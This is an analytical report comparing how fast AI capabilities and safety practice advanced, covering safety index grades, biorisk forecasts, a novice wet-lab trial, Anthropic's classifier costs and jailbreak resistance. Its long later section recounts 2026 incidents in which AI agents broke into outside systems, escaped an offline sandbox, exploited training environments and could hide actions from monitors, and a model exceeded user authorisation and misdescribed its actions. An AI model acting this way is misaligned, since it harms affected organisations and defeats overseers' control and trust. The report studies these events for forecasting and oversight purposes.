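The Roadmap also offers a rough comparison of how fast capabilities and safety practice advanced. Anthropic thought AI might fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have achieved most of its goals by then. It announced that it had met its research threshold in November 2026, slightly ahead of that date. By its own account, it had by then broadly finished the two security projects, published its policy proposals and automated the search for ways around its filters. It had not finished the automated investigations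 or the central records. The broad security improvements, which it had prioritized over the trial of extreme security, weren't due for another eight months. The announcement was based partly on future models, so Anthropic may still have some time to catch up, but its safety schedule left no margin for capabilities to arrive sooner.

### Comparing developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compares AI developers in its AI Safety Index. It collects evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Outside experts then grade each company in several areas, including its safety framework, its handling of current harms and its plans for controlling much more capable AI. Each company also receives an overall grade, from A to F, that combines these grades.

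| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C | D+ | D+ |
| July 2025 | C+ | C | C− |
| December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C |

All three companies' grades rose over the year, and OpenAI's caught up with Anthropic's. This fits Anthropic's hope of a race to the top, but the grades are a poor measure of how fast safety practice improved. The institute changed its indicators between editions, and a company can raise its grade by publishing more about what it already does. The experts also judge each company as a whole, so new safety tests can offset a weaker promise.

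The July 2026 edition found that four companies had weakened or removed commitments to pause, as Williams and Freund feared when Anthropic released version 3. The finding doesn't show that Anthropic's change caused the others, because all the companies face the same competitive pressure and might have acted without Anthropic's example. Separating these explanations would require knowing when each company changed its policy and what reasons it gave. If most rivals changed their policies before February 2026, Anthropic was following them.

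The index's publisher has also taken a side on this issue. In 2023, the institute organised an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the institute published a statement condemning Anthropic for a reckless race towards self-improving AI. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, had already mocked Anthropic over version 3, accusing it of abandoning its safety promises. An organisation that campaigns for pauses has a reason to look closely for broken commitments to pause, and perhaps to grade them harshly. The finding about the four companies is easier to check than the letter grades, because anyone can compare a policy's old and new texts.

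## Forecasts of biological misuse and of the safeguards against it

Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in response to the danger that AI could help people make biological weapons. Forecasters have estimated when AI would reach certain abilities in biology, how much harm might follow, and how far safeguards would reduce that harm. Evidence on some of these estimates arrived within months, and it may show whether people misjudge one of the three more than the others.

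### What the experts expected

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

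Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how that chance would change in 13 scenarios about what AI could do, and with safeguards in place.

| Scenario | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
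| The influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The median expert thought that if AI matched the virologists on this test in early 2026, the risk of an epidemic would rise fivefold, from about one in 330 years to one in 67. The generalists gave similar answers.

The median expert saw slightly more danger in AI passing a test (1.5%) than in AI enabling half of non-experts to make a live virus (1.25%). This is odd, because the test matters mainly as a sign that AI could give that sort of help. Timing may be part of the explanation, since AI that matched virologists in early 2026 would have had two more years to improve by 2028. The difference could also be noise in a survey of 46 people. Even so, respondents seem to have treated a high test score as about as dangerous as the practical ability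 it was supposed to indicate.

The last row assumes that AI companies keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. It also assumes that the law requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This conditional forecast doesn't cover how likely companies and governments are to adopt all of them.

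*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar conclusion by combining historical cases, expert opinion and base rates. It estimates that if the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza rose by 10 percentage points, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates that increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly two million deaths per epidemic. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst epidemics would be.

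### The test result came early

Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical respondent was wrong by at least five years. The institute thought AI had probably also reached another listed ability, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

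AI Digest's respondents also guessed too low, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and chemical risk in 2025, which it did. Forecasters in the earlier tournaments made similar errors on MATH and MMLU.

### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured what people could do with a model's help, rather than what a model can answer by itself on a test. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in a Massachusetts laboratory from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

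The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous content. Everyone worked on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, without guidance and in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

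The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting people's chances by about three quarters to AI more than doubling them.

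Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and found that 21 of the steps were completed by more people in the AI group than in the internet group. They then pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1 (no effect), but they estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped.

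The pooled estimate deserves less weight than a planned comparison, because the researchers added it after so few participants had finished. They had designed the trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it gives better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

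### Forecasts of the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column divides the success rate with AI by the rate without it.

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
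|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast implied that about 21 people in the AI group would finish, but only four did. On the virology test, respondents had made the opposite error and underestimated AI.

The superforecasters came closest here, although they had been further off than the experts on AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. They expected less from AI both times, so their success here may reflect a general expectation of small effects as much as any insight into laboratories. The groups were also small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

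The virologists did worst because they greatly overestimated novices, with or without AI. Their medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, which is very close to what Hong and colleagues found when they pooled the tasks. All the forecasts together imply a ratio of 2.3, which is higher but still inside the trial's interval. Forecasters clearly misjudged how hard the work was, but the trial is too imprecise to show how badly they misjudged AI's effect.

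### Why a high score can mean little help

The models available in the trial included o3, which had matched the virologists on the test. Weaker models therefore can't fully explain the gap between the test results and the laboratory results.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to who asks the questions. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often recommended incorrect materials. People in the AI group asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

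Laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination and recognising when they are healthy. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it helped less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Poor use of the models could be another cause. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

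The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found a much larger effect on written work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan, compared with people who used only the internet. The institute also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that heavier users did better. The last result conflicts with Hong and colleagues' finding on heavier use, but the institute gives no success rates for these studies, so the two are hard to weigh against each other.

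The trial may overstate the danger because participants received a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain. They also did the steps separately, and some tasks were easier than the real work. The trial may also understate the danger, because participants used models from mid-2025, and newer models had much longer time horizons on METR's tasks by the time the results came out. Those tasks are weak evidence of how well a model can teach a novice to handle cells, but a result for o3 is still a poor upper limit for later models.

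### How the harm estimates moved

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median for all 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

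The first of these medians is surprisingly low, because o3 had already matched the virologists by then, and the median expert in the earlier study had said that this would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys had different respondents, so perhaps nobody changed their mind. But experts who expected AI to match virologists only after 2030 may also have assumed that if it happened by early 2026, AI must be progressing much faster in every way. The result would then seem less alarming once it arrived and little else seemed different.

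This is a general weakness of conditional forecasts about capabilities. When respondents estimate the risk if AI gains a capability, they imagine what the world would be like at that point, and the actual world may be different when AI gains it.

As with other rare disasters, one year without an epidemic will hardly test either figure. The historical record is somewhat reassuring. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the US alone produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Few people with the skills to carry out an attack seem to want to. AI could still raise the risk by giving those skills to someone who does. Human-caused outbreaks also include laboratory accidents.

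Another trial could change the estimates more than the first did. When respondents considered a hypothetical repeat in 2026 in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, the estimate was 1.3%.

They didn't expect such a result soon. After learning the first trial's outcome, the median respondent predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Chance alone could easily change the result by more than that. The respondents may be right that laboratory skill improves slowly, but they may also have stayed too close to the latest figure, as the Hypermind forecasters did on MMLU.

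### The cost of safeguards

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company implemented the required protections. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it limited how fast data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise sensitive actions. It also used classifiers, which are language models trained to recognise and block dangerous content. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic could exempt vetted organisations with a legitimate need from them.

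The report described the classifiers' computing overhead as "moderate" and gave no figure. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later stated that the first generation increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) acknowledges that these drawbacks made the system less practical to deploy. The newer version increases computation by about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

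Much of the saving came from running a cheap check on every conversation and a more expensive one only on those it flagged. The costs of the regulations fell in a similar way once companies could look for cheaper ways to comply. A forecast that treated the first measured cost of the safeguards as permanent would have been more than twenty times too high. However, these figures are Anthropic's own, and they leave out staff time and any customers lost to refusals.

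Well before 2025, people had discussed whether such protection was possible, but these discussions were not forecasts that could be scored, which would have needed a date, a maximum cost and a level of resistance to attack. In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Greenblatt (2024) thought it might be hard to make models always refuse dangerous requests, and considered how a company could manage misuse anyway. Anthropic's classifiers follow a similar idea, because they add protection around a model that users might still trick. Anthropic's 2023 policy also implied that ASL-3 was achievable, since the company would otherwise have had to stop releasing more capable models.

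Anthropic made one clear prediction when it activated ASL-3, writing that it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and that it would have to keep improving its defences. This proved correct, but it was easy to predict because no developer had built a system that resisted every attack.

### How strong the safeguards are

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its experts took 10 minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to defeat those of another system released six months later.

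That is about 40 times the effort, but two systems are not enough to establish a trend. If the effort required kept growing at that rate, it would double roughly every five weeks, which is implausible. The institute also found that some very recent systems were much easier to defeat than others, and that protection outside biology was often weaker. It found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Safeguards were stronger mainly because developers had put more work into them, so a forecaster has to judge what each developer will choose to do and can't infer the strength of safeguards from the trend in capabilities.

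Anthropic says that some other companies have adopted similar classifiers for biological weapons, which suggests that competitive pressure did not stop the practice from spreading. But safeguards on the best-protected models do little to prevent misuse of models whose weights are public, because users can remove or switch off those models' protections. The institute estimated that these open models trail the leading closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap holds, safeguards on closed models delay public access to a dangerous ability by less than a year. The delay is still useful if governments and companies use it to strengthen other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

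The median expert's forecast of 0.4% assumed both such screening and closed weights. ASL-3 provides only part of this protection, and only for one company's models. Its success with modest drawbacks shows that one of the assumptions was realistic, but the forecast of a large reduction in risk remains untested.

### Reading a developer's safety level

A developer's choice of safeguards can be misleading evidence of what its models can do. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 although it had not determined that the model needed them. The model had done better than its predecessor on tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic could no longer rule out the need. Anthropic also wanted to start using the protections early so that it could improve them, and said it might return to the lower level if further testing showed that they were unnecessary.

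Uncertainty about the model's abilities therefore led to stronger safety practice. A developer under more competitive pressure could have used the same uncertainty as a reason to wait for proof. A forecasting question on whether Anthropic would apply ASL-3 to a model by June 2025 would have resolved as yes, but nine months later it was still unclear whether that model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons.

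## Safety practice after the AI agent incidents of 2026

Anthropic applied its biological safeguards before anyone had shown that its model needed them. But in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and other AI companies had to change their safety practice after their systems broke into other organisations' computers. The incidents and many of the responses have exact dates, so we can roughly measure how fast practice changes under operational pressure.

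From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser. These agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and Hugging Face's investigators think they were looking for the answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches by their own models during tests.

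| | OpenAI, July | OpenAI, September | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Agent reaches the internet, 20 September | Three breaches during tests, from April |
| Detection | 20 July | About 15 minutes | By July |
| Disclosure | 21 July | 25 September | 30 July |
| Measure taken | Two-week pause in some training, announced 18 August | Pause in all tool use by the most capable models | External cyber tests halted, some training paused for several weeks |
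| Restart | Largest run, 28 August | 1 October | Most of the paused training, by 31 August |
| Recurrence | 20 September | Unclear | Unclear |

No single figure describes how fast a company responded, because reacting to the problem, putting a measure in place and making the measure hold are separate steps. OpenAI did them at very different speeds. It disclosed the July attack a day after discovering its part in it. It restarted its largest training run under new controls 39 days after the discovery, and had a new failure 23 days after the restart.

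### Reacting

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew that its agents were responsible for the attack, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the agents on 20 July and moved to shut them down. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access.

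But OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided not to stop the test. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July came one day after it discovered the attack, but 24 days after the June alert and almost eight weeks after the first observations. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

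OpenAI was much slower in the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. One of OpenAI's agents gained access to the Medicare portal in June. OpenAI found this out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. That was 72 to 101 days after the access, depending on the date in June, and at least ten days after OpenAI found out. Searching old records for an agent's activity may be technically hard, but reporting a known breach requires no new technology.

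On 16 October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Outsiders found some incidents first. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, reports that in September Transluce, an independent AI research group, identified attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico that OpenAI had not disclosed.

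The Hugging Face attack is therefore a poor guide to how fast OpenAI usually reacts. Hugging Face had noticed the attack and announced it publicly, which made it easier for OpenAI to find and harder to keep quiet. Without such a victim, an incident could go unnoticed for months. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A forecaster who looked only at incidents that became public at once would greatly underestimate reaction times.

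### Putting measures in place

OpenAI announced its new measures on 18 August, 29 days after it discovered the attack. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated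 checks, which should produce an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Safety practice went from partial monitoring to a written standard with time limits in about a month, which is fast even compared with the growth of AI capabilities. The length of tasks AI can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and OpenAI needed about a third of that time, 39 days, before restarting its largest run. But writing a standard is easier than meeting it, so this comparison overstates how fast safety practice improved.

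The measures were also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and acknowledges delays to its research. Fortune (2026) reports expert estimates that the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. Monitoring may become cheaper, as Anthropic's biological classifiers did, but watching an agent work for hours is a different task from checking a conversation.

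OpenAI gives both the Hugging Face attack and a worrying test result for its next model, Astra, as reasons for its August slowdown. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The 39 days therefore measure OpenAI's response to both, and it might have restarted sooner after the attack alone.

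### Anthropic's quieter pause

Anthropic's breaches took place in outside organisations' test environments and, according to Anadolu Agency, dated back to April. After disclosing them on 30 July, Anthropic halted external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes building a new classifier to monitor this training. Most training had resumed by then, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer version of the classifier.

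Reports differ on when the external tests resumed. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic was lifting the halt, while Gizmodo found no end date for the halt in the same announcement.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The move began in early April, at about the time Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic announced the move in August, after the July disclosures, but the April start is evidence that it acted before the incidents became public. This early work strengthened Anthropic's own systems and did little to protect tests that ran on someone else's. Anthropic has since asked outside testers to improve their precautions too.

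On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as publicly diverging. On 26 August, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some of its training as well. Before then, outsiders could easily have concluded that only OpenAI had slowed down. A forecasting question about whether Anthropic had paused any training might have had a different answer if it closed on 19 August rather than 1 September.

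### Making the measures hold

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. It sent at least 20 queries to a public chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. This did far less harm than the July attack, but it was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its August measures only 33 days earlier.

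OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe, assumed that the model would not be able to reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). The model did reach the internet, but monitoring raised an alert after about 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, and a reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and OpenAI took roughly two and a half hours to stop it by hand.

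The alert therefore came within OpenAI's August time limit. If it was one of the most serious kind, staff took about five times as long to stop the run as the standard allowed. OpenAI had greatly improved its detection since the Hugging Face attack, which it detected nine days after it began, but had not made sure that staff would stop a run promptly after an alert.

The improvement in detection is also less certain than it looks from these two figures, because they leave out incidents that nobody has discovered yet. Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to Fortune's questions about the incident when Kahn wrote about it.

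The September failure also shows that fixing one cause of the behaviour was not enough to prevent it. When OpenAI investigated the July attack, it found that some of its training had rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their proper tools failed. In September, the training correctly penalised what the agent did, but the agent did it anyway. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

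The failure came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, but a single failure is only weak evidence of how often the company's controls fail. If failures occur at a constant average rate, a first failure after 23 days is compatible with anything from one every six days to one every two and a half years (95% interval). It is also unclear whether the agent belonged to the restarted run. The failure is still strong evidence that the August measures had a gap.

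### The second pause

After the September failure, OpenAI paused all training, testing and other use of its most capable models that involved tools. This was broader than the August pause, but OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the failure. During the pause, it red-teamed its restricted environments by having teams of AI agents try to escape from them. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

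OpenAI had also red-teamed its research environments during the first pause, but the gap that the agent used in September remained. Passing another round of tests is therefore limited reassurance. In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI claims only that its tests revealed no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed. There could still be routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones where the monitors would catch the agent.

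Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, asked in September whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick patch and restart. The length of the pause doesn't show which it did. Eleven days was enough to find and repair specific flaws, but OpenAI would need much longer to show that its agents had stopped looking for new flaws.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

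### Delayed and shelved releases

OpenAI also delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's safeguards, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI created a test, based on the July attack, of whether a model facing very hard hacking tasks would try to break into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far and began releasing it on 3 September.

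Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. The two results came from different tests, so they don't contradict each other. But a developer that builds a test around its last incident may mainly learn whether it has prevented a repeat of that incident.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always describe its actions truthfully. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also said that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model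 may also be more willing to carry on without permission.

This decision is better evidence of caution than either training pause, because OpenAI acted on a test before the model reached the public. It also gave up a launch planned for the month after its previous release. GPT-6.1 Astra was not involved in the September failure, so OpenAI could have treated the two matters as unrelated and released it. But OpenAI made the decision under intense public scrutiny, so it doesn't show what the company would have done with the same test results a year earlier.

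In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests specifically for such misbehaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. It still considers the worst behaviour hard to identify before release and expects monitoring to get harder as models improve.

### Pressure from courts and outside researchers

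On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to protect the public from its agents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 such incidents public. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure of 80 doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

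If the figures are right, then four months after the Hugging Face attack the public had heard about at most a third of the incidents. This matters for measuring safety practice because a rise in reported incidents could come from more failures or from better disclosure. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds can also look worse than one that does neither.

The lawsuit also asks the court to order changes in how OpenAI works. Such an order would be binding, unlike the accord that major AI companies signed with the White House in September.

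OpenAI has given four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce) access to its internal systems in a pilot programme. They can study unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems (Inc. Russia, 2026). Apollo Research will look for signs that models are sabotaging work or hiding unwanted behaviour, but only in models and training periods agreed in advance. OpenAI can also withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. In October, METR and Redwood had been unable to check whether fixes worked. The programme should make this easier, provided that OpenAI lets the researchers examine the relevant systems.

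### What forecasters had expected

Pauses and delayed releases can be forecast, but the surveys and models from before July 2026 give no probability that can be scored against these events. AI Digest's survey for 2026 covered benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift. The AI Futures Project assumed no slowdown in its main dates for automated coding.

Oliver Habryka's prediction market came closer, but it was about whether Anthropic's safety policy would force the company to pause. Anthropic paused some training that summer because of incidents, not because the policy forced it to. Traders who saw almost no chance of a forced pause could therefore have been right about the policy and still have been surprised that Anthropic paused.

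Even a forecast on the right subject would have needed a careful definition of "pause". eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that OpenAI's August pause was limited, since smaller training runs and work on products continued. The question "Will OpenAI pause training on safety grounds in 2026?" would resolve as yes if a two-week halt to one kind of training counts, and as no if the company has to stop all training.

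### Did the companies adapt quickly?

On one reading, AI companies adapted faster than their weakened promises suggested. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but it paused some training that summer and the general release of new advanced models in November. OpenAI held back its largest training run for weeks and shelved a finished model. Both companies had strong commercial reasons to keep going because they were preparing to sell shares to the public. A forecaster who had predicted from the policies alone that neither would slow down would have been wrong.

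The other reading is that they acted only after harm, and that the fix failed within weeks. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June but let the test continue. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did, and outside researchers found several of the later incidents. After OpenAI strengthened its controls, an agent got past them in September.

The evidence for the first reading is strongest on willingness to act. The pauses were real, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI would sometimes act on a test result alone. But competitive pressure may have been unusually weak, because the two leading developers had similar incidents at the same time and both slowed down, so neither saw a rival without problems move ahead. A company that finds a fault its competitors don't share may not show the same restraint.

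The second reading is more convincing about whether the actions worked. It also shows the main error a forecaster could have made in August 2026 after correcting for sleepwalk bias. She could have correctly predicted that OpenAI would respond forcefully, but then assumed that this would solve the problem. By late September, OpenAI could detect an escape within minutes but still needed hours to stop one.

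## Methods for setting expectations about the next year

Forecasters can guard against expecting too little or too much by following a fixed procedure. They define the question, find a current starting value, compute the two baselines, and widen the interval to match past errors. They then combine independent forecasts, state what they assume about pauses, and keep a record they can score. The procedure works best on capabilities, where there are numbers to start from. The running example below is the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2027.

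### Fixing the question

As Costa notes, a model's score also depends on the benchmark version, the prompts or agent software, the computing budget and the judge, so a change in any of these can move the score even if the model stays the same. A usable question therefore specifies the source and the date: "What is the highest score of any publicly released model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as shown on Epoch AI's website on 3 September 2027?" It also needs a rule that the forecaster will convert the answer back to the old scale if Epoch AI moves the two scores that anchor the scale.

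The forecaster should also check that she has picked the right quantity to forecast. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on its index of AI models, at about 40% of the cost per task. The top score stayed the same while the cost of reaching it fell by about 60%, so anyone who wants to know how widely people will use such systems should probably forecast the cost.

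Forecasting questions are harder to settle when their answers aren't numbers. Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After a run of news about AI proving obscure theorems, she thought the prediction had clearly failed, but when she graded it in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the answer more ambiguous.

### The starting value and the baselines

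Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, so the "no change" forecast for September 2027 is 167. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Between GPT-5 and Astra, it rose by 17 points in just under 13 months, or about 16 a year. Extending these trends gives a forecast of 181 to 183. The choice of window changed the time-horizon forecasts more than fivefold, but it changes this one by only 2 points.

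An old starting value can cause a larger error. It caused part of the revenue miss in AI Digest's 2025 survey, and the AI Futures Project attributes its poor grade on uplift mainly to a starting estimate that was too high. The figure of 167 could also go out of date, because Anthropic released a stronger model on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI followed with the model described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If either model scored 174, for example, adding 14 to 16 points would give a forecast of 188 to 190 for November 2027.

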